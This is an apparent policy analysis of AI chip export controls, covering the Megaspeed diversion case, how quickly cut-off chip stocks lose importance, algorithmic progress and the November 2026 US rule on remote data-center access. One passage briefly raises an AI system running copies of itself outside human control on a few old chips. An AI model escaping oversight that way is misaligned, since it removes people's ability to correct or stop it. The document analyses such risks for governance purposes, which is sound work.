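Megaspeed is a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). In November 2026, Megaspeed became the best-known case of chips that may not be where they are supposed to be. Reports about it tend to mix what officials have confirmed with what journalists have alleged.

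The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce opened an investigation into possible export violations in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

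On November 23 BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reported that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips to unauthorized users. The rule does not state that any diversion took place. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed as of November 24.

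Claims about where the chips went remain unproven. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had cataloged servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, since most seem to be newer Blackwell chips. They could be in China, in storage, or at a site Nvidia never visited, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. Bloomberg later reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder. No court has tested that report, and a link to the founder would not prove that the chips came from Megaspeed's imports.

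Reuters obtained internal records with 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, notes that the total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so it does not measure what Megaspeed spent or earned. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba that is also now on the Entity List, appears repeatedly as a customer for computing services. One agreement with Apex added 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If the figure refers to 8-bit operations without sparsity, that is the computing power of about 22,600 H100s.

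Another entry records a July 2025 order for $804 million of Blackwell systems from Aivres, a server company in California. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month earlier. If Aivres filled the order, Nvidia's refusal to sell did not stop a middleman from selling. But Reuters could not establish which transactions went ahead, who used the equipment, or whether anyone had obtained the required licenses.

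The companies deny wrongdoing. Megaspeed has said it complies with all applicable laws, and it has announced an audit to account for its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

The affair supports the critics' case even if Megaspeed did nothing illegal. In November 2026, more than a year after agents had visited the company, Malaysia's trade ministry was still working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local unit had re-exported its chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026)). If Alibaba was renting the chips where they were installed, the arrangement may have been lawful, and a Chinese company would have been using chips that it could not have imported. Whether Megaspeed needed a license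 to buy the chips is unsettled. The answer depends partly on who ultimately owns the company, and American investigators are also looking into its ownership, according to Thairath Online's summary of earlier Bloomberg reporting.

Events after the listing are more encouraging for people who want to govern chips already in use. Malaysia advised data-center operators not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services (CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026)). The operator DayOne then cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit (Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026)). Pressure on landlords can work because chips need a building and power to run, but it works only on chips whose landlord is known. Any chips that had already left Megaspeed's sites would be unaffected.

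### Tracking new chips and tracking old ones

Barnett judges new chips "considerably easier" to track than chips already sold, partly because inspectors would have to watch only a few factories. This is unlikely to change soon, because new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

Existing chips are harder to find, partly because smuggled ones may leave no formal records. Some states may also refuse to take part in a count. Diplomatic or economic pressure might work on a few of them, but it would not be enough if they held large numbers of chips. An honest government can show inspectors every chip it has declared, but it can't easily prove to its rivals that it has no others, especially if it won't open its military sites.

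Barnett uses the comparison to argue for keeping chip production concentrated, but it also supports the other side of the debate. Every chip becomes harder to track once it leaves the factory. A register that followed each chip from the day it was made would help with future deliveries. So would Barnett's proposal for tamper-resistant mechanisms that let a chip work only if it can prove its location. But designers would have to build these mechanisms into the next generation of chips, so the millions already sold would not have them.

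Barnett also proposes limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them remote access to large data centers instead. This would keep the hardware in places that are easy to find. People would also do more computing on chips they don't own, so it would become more important for cloud companies to know who their customers are.

### A few chips can run what thousands trained

Whether there are enough untracked chips to do anything dangerous depends on the task. Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but that a single cluster of only a few GPUs can then run it.

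The size of the models makes this plausible. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, which take up about one terabyte for the largest openly available models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the weights, and two ordinary servers contain 16. Serving many users at once takes more chips, but training takes hundreds or thousands of times as many as those two servers contain.

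A government that wants to prevent the training of a dangerous model can concentrate on clusters of many thousands of chips. If such a model already exists and someone has stolen or published it, the government has to worry about every pair of servers. The weights fit on one hard drive, and Barnett argues that how to verify that every copy has been deleted is an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Cutting off new chips would then do little, because anyone with a copy could run it on a few old ones. The same would be true of an AI system running copies of itself outside human control.

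Some harmful uses would take much more hardware than this. A single copy on 16 chips works at a limited speed, and a project that needed thousands of copies working together would take tens of thousands of chips. Barnett accepts that if a model became dangerous only when given a great deal of computing power, the danger might be confined to large clusters that authorities could already be monitoring. Barnett also sees a use for controlling production. Because it is so hard to restrict the running of a model, governments should prevent anyone from training a dangerous one, and control over new chips and large clusters helps them do that. The small amount of hardware needed to run a model is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on production controls after a dangerous model exists than before.

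### The reply that most chips are easy to find

Advocates of upstream control can answer that the critics are describing a small part of the world's computing power. Barnett agrees that the vast majority of it, measured by performance, is in relatively few large data centers. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States, and a few large cloud companies own much of it. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips is 3 percent of the world total, and the top of its range is about 7 percent. If authorities can find nearly all the large sites and smugglers have only a small share of the chips, perhaps the chips that escape control don't matter very much.

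This answers the claim that existing chips are impossible to find better than it answers the claim that nobody governs them. Satellite images and power bills can reveal a large data center, but they can't identify the customers using it or the models they are running. Most of the rentable chips in the estimate of 9 million are in known places, but controlling how they are used requires somebody to set rules for the operators and check that they follow them. This is the downstream oversight that the critics are asking for.

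The reply also depends on measuring the remaining chips as a share of the total. Barnett warns that a large enough number of untracked chips could undermine restrictions on AI even if a large share remained easy to track. Three percent of the world's compute is 660,000 H100-equivalents, more than six times Barnett's upper figure for training a leading model. In practice, these chips belong to many owners. One dealer in the Chinese gray market told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A company with 300 chips could not train a leading model, but at 16 chips per copy it could run 18 copies of one, and a company with 2,000 could run 125.

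Larger diversions would be more worrying for training. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. Epoch AI estimates that the full amount would be about 80,000 chips. By Barnett's lower figure of 10,000 chips, a single owner with even half of them would have enough to train a leading model, at a site that might not appear in any supplier's records.

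## How quickly existing chips lose importance when new supply stops

The two sides disagree in large part about whether a holder's share of the world's compute matters more than the amount it has. A cutoff barely changes the amount, but it reduces the share at a rate that depends on how fast everyone else's compute grows.

### How much compute exists, and how fast the total grows

In January 2026, an Epoch AI data release put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that suppliers had sold around 20 million by the end of 2025. Much of the difference is probably due to timing, since the same article puts sales through September 2025 at about 16 million.

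Some of those 20 million were not yet running. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if the usual delay was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two.

Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the computing capacity of all chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold in a year. Suppliers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, so the total by mid-2026 would be roughly 31 million. The true figure could be several million higher or lower, because both inputs are rounded and most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips have an uncertainty range of about a factor of two.

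The stock tripled in 2025. Sales have grown a little more slowly. Epoch AI found that the compute sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. When sales grow at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate approaches that rate too. If the stock went from 6.7 million to 20 million in 2025, suppliers added 13.3 million that year. Adding 2.5 times as much in 2026 would bring the stock to about 53 million, 2.7 times its level at the end of 2025. Another 2.5-fold increase in sales in 2027 would bring it to about 137 million, 2.6 times its level a year earlier.

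It is hard to say how long this growth can continue. Epoch AI saw some signs of further slowing, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Money may become the limit, because Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and that spending already took up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, old chips would stay important for much longer.

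### The age of the world's chips

A short formula gives the share of the stock that is younger than a certain age. If the stock multiplies by G every year, then T years ago it was G^(−T) times its present size. Suppliers have delivered the rest since then, so:

Share younger than T years = 1 − G^(−T)

At G = 3, this gives 1 − 1/3, so 67 percent of the world's compute is less than a year old. At G = 2.5, the figure is 60 percent. The formula leaves out retirements, which mostly remove old chips, so the real share of chips less than a year old should be somewhat higher.

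The same factor, G^(−T), also gives the fraction of its original share that a holder keeps T years after its suppliers cut it off. For a holder that starts with 5 percent of the world's compute:

| World growth per year | Compute under 1 year old | Compute under 2 years old | Holder's share after 1 year | Holder's share after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 67% | 89% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
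| 1.5-fold | 33% | 56% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

Sales shift abruptly from one generation of chips to the next. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $23 billion on H100s and the closely related H200s in the third quarter of 2024. By the last quarter of 2025, spending on them had fallen to $0.6 billion, while spending on two types of chip from the newer Blackwell generation had reached $47.5 billion.

For running AI agents, old chips lose importance faster than the table suggests. The H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic performance, and newer chips have improved more than that at running agents. Li estimates 4.6-fold growth in the world's capacity for running agents in one year. At that rate, a holder with 5 percent of the world total would have 1.1 percent after one year and about 0.2 percent after two.

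### A holder with 5 percent

Suppose a country has 750,000 H100-equivalents, 5 percent of a world stock of 15 million, when its suppliers cut it off. Its stock stays at 750,000 while the world stock keeps tripling every year. After one year, the world has 45 million and the country's share is 1.7 percent. After two years, the world has 135 million and the share is 0.6 percent.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. Their share had been falling even though China makes some of its own chips and suppliers had never cut it off completely.

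The share falls so fast because 750,000 H100-equivalents is small next to current production. Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, TPU production alone would match the country's whole stock in about five weeks.

However, 750,000 H100-equivalents is a lot by the standards of AI developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. A country that stayed at 750,000 would have started 2025 with about twice OpenAI's compute and ended it with less than half, even if it lost no chips. It would still have had more than SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers in the data, which used about 615,000.

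Epoch AI also estimates that a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at the same time, so 750,000 would still be enough for many runs. If the country instead used its chips to run a finished model, at 16 H100s per copy, it could run almost 47,000 copies.

A country that expected a cutoff might stockpile chips. If it doubled its stock to 1.5 million, it would start with twice the share, but if the world total tripled each year, its share would fall back to the earlier level in under eight months. Stockpiling is therefore a poor way to keep up with competitors. But the country would still have the extra 750,000 chips, which it could use to run a second large project or a single project twice as big.

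This assumes that suppliers keep selling to everyone else. If a coalition stopped all production, the world stock would stop growing once the chips already in the pipeline had arrived, and the country's share would then stay constant. A general halt would limit the world's total compute. If that total would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, a full year without deliveries would leave it at 40 percent of what it would have been. Upstream control can make an old stock less important only if other stocks grow, which may be unwelcome to a government worried about AI development everywhere.

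### Failures, lifetimes and electricity

Chips wear out, and a holder without suppliers can't replace them. How quickly they wear out is uncertain. Epoch AI describes chip lifetimes as controversial and does not subtract retired chips from its totals. It expects many chips sold in 2023 or earlier to still be in service.

Even without knowing the failure rate, we can calculate how much it would matter. If 10 percent of the country's chips failed for good each year, it would have about 608,000 H100-equivalents left after two years and about 443,000 after five. The stock would take 6.6 years to halve, or 13.5 years if only 5 percent failed each year. Even if 20 percent failed each year, the country would have about 246,000 after five years, more than twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2023.

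Chip failures make little difference to the country's share of world compute. If 10 percent of its chips failed in a year while the world stock tripled, its share would be 1.5 percent at the end of that year, compared with 1.7 percent without failures. Failures matter far more for the total amount of computing the country can do. Even under a ban on servicing, the owner could take parts from broken servers to repair others.

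Most evidence about the useful life of AI chips comes from owners who could buy new ones. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI measured the time between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across chip designs. IFP, a Washington think tank, also puts the figure at roughly four years. It found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips, the generation of the H100. By then, Blackwell chips accounted for almost twice as much installed compute as Hopper chips.

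Developers in these cases stopped using a chip for their largest models because a better one was available, although the old chip could still work. A country without new supply would have no better chip to switch to, so it would probably keep training its most advanced models on the same hardware for more than four years.

Electricity costs are another reason to retire old chips, but a weak one for a government that has already bought them. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the data center roughly doubles this. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the chip all year costs about $980, compared with a 2025 purchase price of about $26,000. The country in the example would need about a gigawatt of power and would pay around $740 million a year for it, after spending close to $20 billion on the chips.

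A commercial owner with access to new chips would reach a different decision eventually. According to Epoch AI, the computing performance that a dollar buys has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023, and the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every 2.7 years. Consider an owner who has a $26,000 chip with a power bill of $980 a year and who spreads the cost of any replacement over four years:

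| Age of the old chip | Yearly cost of running it | Yearly cost of buying and running new hardware with the same performance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $980 | about $1,160 |
| 6 years | $980 | about $800 |

On these assumptions, replacement becomes cheaper sometime in the sixth year. The calculation leaves out servers, buildings and staff, and the cost of new servers would delay replacement further. The 2026 shortage also delays it. Epoch AI reported that hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30 percent early that year.

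Scarce power can lead an owner to retire chips sooner. If a data center can't get a larger grid connection, its old chips take up power that newer ones would use to do more work. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released in 2020. But a country that can't buy B200s doesn't have this reason to retire its A100s.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. These gains apply to installed chips as much as to new ones, so an existing stock can become more useful over time even as some chips fail.

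The effect is easy to quantify. If a stock is too small by a factor of k for a certain training run, and the compute required falls by a factor of a each year, the stock becomes sufficient after:

T = ln k / ln a years

Suppose the most advanced training run today needs ten times as much compute as a country can supply. At a = 3, the country can train an equally capable model after ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years. At a = 60, it can do so in less than seven months.

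| Stock is too small by a factor of | Wait at 3-fold progress per year | Wait at 60-fold progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 13 months |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 20 months |

In 100 days, 750,000 H100s working at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations. A run ten times too large for them would need about 2.6 × 10²⁸.

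These waiting times assume, among other things, that the country can use its whole stock as a single cluster. That is physically possible. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed a Microsoft site in Atlanta with 769,000 H100-equivalents and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis with almost 1.5 million. But a country's chips usually belong to many companies in many places, and the government would have to move them or find a way to train one model across several sites. If it could bring together only a tenth of its stock, the wait would be 2.1 years longer at the low rate of progress and seven months longer at the high rate.

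The country would also have to stop using those chips for anything else during the run. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training and the rest to serve users, and a government might be reluctant to shut down popular services for three months. If the country used only half of its chips for the run, the wait would grow by about eight months at the low rate and two months at the high rate.

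A more serious uncertainty is whether the country would learn of the new methods. It could read published research and might hire people who knew the rest, but companies keep much of their work secret. It could also try to discover the methods itself, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI found that experiments used more of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 than final training runs did. Some methods also rely on features of newer chips, such as faster arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, and would help less on older chips.

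But the country might not have to train the model, because it could download one with published weights. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best of these open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was as good at cybersecurity tasks as the leading closed models had been six or seven months earlier. As long as developers keep publishing models this capable, the delay could be closer to half a year than to two years, however many chips the country has.

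AI systems might also speed up the research. Barnett is especially concerned about models that could automate AI research, because they could make algorithms more efficient without any large training runs. A country with enough chips to run thousands of copies of such a model could use those copies to find ways to get more out of its existing hardware.

### Falling behind and still advancing

Better algorithms would not help the country catch up, because its competitors would use them too and would have more chips each year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- or fivefold annually, according to Epoch AI, although data on recent models are limited. If that growth continued, a country that began with a tenth of the compute needed for a leading run would, after two years, have between 1/160 and 1/250 of the compute needed for one. A few weeks after that, at the low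 rate of algorithmic progress, it could train a model as capable as the leading one was at the cutoff.

Advocates of upstream control are right that a project without new chips soon falls behind, within a year or two at current growth rates. That may be enough for a government that uses export controls mainly to stay ahead of a rival in business or military technology. But the cutoff doesn't limit what the rival can eventually build, and a model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous however far it is behind the best one. Export controls would delay such a model, but on the estimates above the delay could be as short as seven months or as long as several years.

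A delay could still help if governments and companies used it to prepare defenses, but extending it would take other measures. Barnett argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also need to restrict some research, because otherwise any limit on the size of training runs would have to keep falling. At threefold progress a year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 10²⁵ within 2.1 years to block equally capable models.

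Smaller and smaller clusters would also become capable of dangerous training. A gray-market buyer with 300 chips could train a model equal to one that takes 100,000 GPUs today after about 5.3 years at threefold annual progress, or after about 17 months at sixtyfold annual progress.

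## Whether access to new chips can be used to govern existing ones

Whoever controls the supply of new chips can make each delivery depend on how the buyer uses the chips it already has. This is a middle position between upstream control and downstream oversight. It relies on the threat to stop deliveries, which can change a buyer's behavior sooner than an actual cutoff can. An operator that still wants to buy may accept conditions on all the chips it owns, while one that has already lost its suppliers can run its old chips however it likes.

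Control over new chips gives bargaining power over operators of existing ones because operators have to keep adding chips to maintain their share of the world's growing compute. If that compute grows 2.5-fold a year, an operator with 10,000 H100s has to add the equivalent of 15,000 within a year, more than its entire current stock, and a total of 52,500 within two years.

Whether an operator gives in depends on what else it could do with its old chips. Suppose a government tells three operators to stop renting to a Chinese company. Each rents the company 10,000 H100s at $2 per chip per hour, earning about $175 million a year. Operators A and C each plan to buy 15,000 new chips and expect $4,000 a year in profit per chip, while B plans to buy none. A and B could rent their old chips to somebody else at a 10 percent discount. C could find new customers for only half of its old chips.

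| Operator | Yearly income lost by dropping the customer | Yearly profit lost without new chips | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $17.5 million | $60 million | Drop the customer |
| B | $17.5 million | None | Keep the customer |
| C | $87.6 million | $60 million | Keep the customer |

During a shortage, most growing operators probably resemble A, because somebody else will take the chips. C's problem could still be common in Southeast Asia, where Chinese firms dominate the rental market (Garcia Herrero 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). If every operator there dropped its Chinese customers in the same month, the operators would all be looking for new customers at once.

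### Earlier attempts to attach conditions

In autumn 2024, BIS opened the Data Center Validated End User program. An operator that passed a review of its security and its customers could receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, it had to report to BIS and let American officials conduct on-site reviews. The program was voluntary, so an operator that disliked the terms could still apply for ordinary licenses.

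The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the bargain to much of the world through a system of tiers. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as giving companies and countries access to large clusters of chips if they accepted certain safety and security measures. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS abandoned it that month amid protests from industry and allied governments. Nobody learned how many buyers would have accepted the terms.

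The January 2026 policy on chip sales to China attached conditions to individual licenses. Besides requiring laboratory tests, customer screening and lists of remote users, the Federal Register text capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. Exporters also had to show that the sales would not take foundry capacity away from American customers. These terms applied to new purchases and did not clearly oblige a Chinese cloud company to account for GPUs it had bought years earlier.

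### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further with a 132-page rule, described in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The agency said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

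Following Executive Order 14434, official American texts now use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an ordinary AI chip. Researchers usually reserve the word "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, but the rule does not depend on anyone having built such a system.

The main provision requires a license to export or reexport an advanced chip, or to transfer it within a foreign country, if the sender knows it is going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to listed customers. This report uses "listed customers" to mean companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The provision applies wherever the data center is located abroad. BIS decides on applications case by case.

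A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP in aggregate. An H100 scores 15,832, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

About 95 ordinary servers hold that many chips, and they draw roughly a megawatt. The average Malaysian data center has a maximum demand of around 200 megawatts, based on the 117 data centers and combined demand of about 23,500 megawatts reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Garcia Herrero concludes that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center. But the threshold counts only the compute that goes to listed customers, so a huge site that rents a few hundred chips to a Chinese company can stay below it.

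An operator can't avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning sites with network connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s at each of two sites. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which on its own requires no license under this provision. If the sites are linked, their combined 15.8 million TPP puts the operator over the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves listed customers from the rest.

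The license requirement still applies after a chip is delivered. If a data center bought its chips for European customers and later starts renting a significant volume to a listed customer, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer needs a license for the change. This is true even for a company that had no part in the original purchase. It may be unclear who should apply for the license, because several companies can share responsibility for the same chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian unit of Megaspeed operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba inside a data center belonging to a third company, YTL.

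Building the chips into foreign equipment does not avoid the rule either. American export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this rule makes no such exception for the chips it covers.

A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. An earlier draft reportedly listed seven countries, including Norway and South Africa (황, 2026, *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*). Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

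The data-center provision separately exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS argues that these do not pose the same threat to national security.

Some invented cases show how the two license requirements fit together:

| Shipment of 5,000 H100s | License under the new provisions? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| To a Norwegian data center with no listed customers | No | Norway is not one of the five countries |
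| To a Norwegian data center that will rent 2,000 H100s to a Beijing company for training language models | Yes | The customer gets 31.7 million TPP |
| To an unlinked Norwegian data center that will rent 500 H100s to the Beijing company | No | The customer gets 7.9 million TPP |
| To a Singaporean company's data center in Malaysia with no listed customers | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
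| To an American company's data center in Malaysia with no listed customers | No, but the exporter files reports | The American exemption applies |
| To an American company's data center in Malaysia that will rent 2,000 H100s to the Beijing company | Yes | The American exemption does not cover the data-center provision |

### Ninety days, or no more chips

These provisions mostly concern new deliveries and new uses, but the rule also covers data centers that were already providing significant compute to listed customers before November 19. To continue, they must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, "or face future export restrictions".

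This clause uses control over new chips to govern existing ones. The existing chips may have been in a Malaysian data center since 2024, and their owner may have bought them lawfully. BIS threatens the owner's next purchase but does not propose to remove the existing chips or switch them off.

Even without the clause, an operator would need a license for new chips at a site that served listed customers above the threshold. But it could try to keep the Chinese customers at an old site and buy chips for a new, unlinked one. A restriction on the company itself would block this, and the wording seems broad enough to allow one. BIS does not specify which restrictions it means. For foreign companies involved in evading the rule, it mentions the Entity List and temporary export bans, and either could apply to all of a company's sites.

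An operator can apply for the license instead of dropping its customers or defying BIS. BIS would learn about a large computing arrangement from the application and could attach conditions to its approval. If most operators applied, BIS would learn a good deal about Chinese use of foreign data centers, including the use of chips it had never licensed for that purpose.

The timing could cause trouble, however, because the clause requires operators to obtain a license within 90 days, not just apply for one. BIS reviews each case individually, so a slow review could leave a cooperative operator in the same position as one that ignored the deadline. Public comments are due by January 19, 2027, 29 days before the 90-day period ends, which leaves BIS little time to fix the clause.

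### The legal objections

Cloud companies had good reason to think that the export rules did not cover renting out chips. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). According to the alert, the new rule narrows this position considerably but does not entirely overturn it. BIS still licenses the movement of the chip, or a change in its use, rather than the rental itself, but it treats the rental as the reason a license is necessary.

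That reasoning is easier to defend for future customers than for existing ones. Export law treats a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer. An operator that takes on a Chinese customer in 2027 makes such a change, so there is a transfer for BIS to license. But if an operator's chips have served the same Chinese customer since 2024, neither the end use nor the end user changed when the rule took effect, and it is unclear which act would need a license. This may be why BIS threatened future restrictions instead of declaring the existing service illegal.

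BIS also makes claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable" and suggests that affected companies consider raising concerns with the agency. A company that applies for a license has to describe what it has been doing, so if BIS believes the past service was already a violation, the application could be used as evidence against the company.

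Congress has also been working on a law for the same purpose. 황 reports that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would allow restrictions on cloud access to advanced technology. Opponents of the rule could argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power. The agency could reply that it is regulating chips, as it always has, and that the bill would let it regulate the cloud service directly, including where no chip moves or changes use.

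Others may object to how the government made the rule. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, which led a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations to tell Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The government also put it into effect before taking public comments, citing the Export Control Reform Act. This objection is probably weaker in court, because the act exempts export controls from the usual comment procedure and from much of ordinary judicial review. For the same reason, a foreign operator with a good argument about its existing customers might struggle to get a court to hear it.

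### The first weeks

Governments and large customers quickly took the rule seriously. By November 18, Malaysia had announced that data centers there must comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021 and has much to lose if American suppliers stop selling to it. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter export rules, which puts pressure on host governments as well as operators. On November 19, Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad and said it was still assessing the consequences (*Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

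Banks reacted most strongly. Bloomberg reported on November 25 that lenders had slowed or paused financing for data centers serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the report, which identified four loans totaling $7.8 billion that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The largest was a $6.6 billion loan for Bridge Data Centres, which has ByteDance among its customers in Malaysia. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause that makes the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls and could let the lenders declare a default if it doesn't. One bank turned down a $372 million loan for another operator, Digital Halo, whose Malaysian site serves Alibaba.

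The banks' caution may extend American leverage to some operators that need no more chips. Operator B in the example above had no reason to give up its Chinese customer. But if B still owes money on its data center and its loan agreement contains such a clause, keeping the customer could put the whole business at risk. Lenders also have staff who check on borrowers for years after making a loan, which BIS can't easily match. Loans to data-center companies in the Asia-Pacific region have grown from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $49 billion, which means many operators are in debt. However, the older loans may lack the clause, and operators that paid in cash have no lender.

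So far, the evidence concerns planned capacity much more than chips already in use. A property consultant in Johor, Malaysia's main data-center region, told Mustaffa that capital had become "more selective" but had not left the market. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. Faisal found no report of a canceled loan. None of these accounts mentions an operator that has applied for a license under the 90-day clause or ended an existing contract because of it. DayOne cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, but it did so after that unit was added to the Entity List, a more direct form of pressure. The better test will come in February 2027, when operators with listed customers will have had to choose.

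### Operators that can ignore the threat

The threat of withholding new chips is weakest against an operator that has all the chips it wants. A company with 2,000 H100s and no debt could keep serving a Chinese customer for as long as the chips lasted. Even being placed on the Entity List would deprive it of little besides American spare parts and support. An operator may also plan to buy as much as it can under the present terms and disregard them once the chips arrive. Governments that use conditional supply therefore benefit from small, frequent deliveries, which keep the buyer waiting for the next one, though buyers would rather have fewer, larger ones.

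Some operators may doubt that the threat will last. BIS released the rule on the day President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with President Xi. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that Trump often makes punitive threats over technology before such meetings. An operator that expects Washington to trade the rule away has little reason to give up a large customer by February. But S&P Global Ratings expected operators and banks to stay cautious about new projects even if the government reversed the rule immediately, because they had seen how far American policy could reach.

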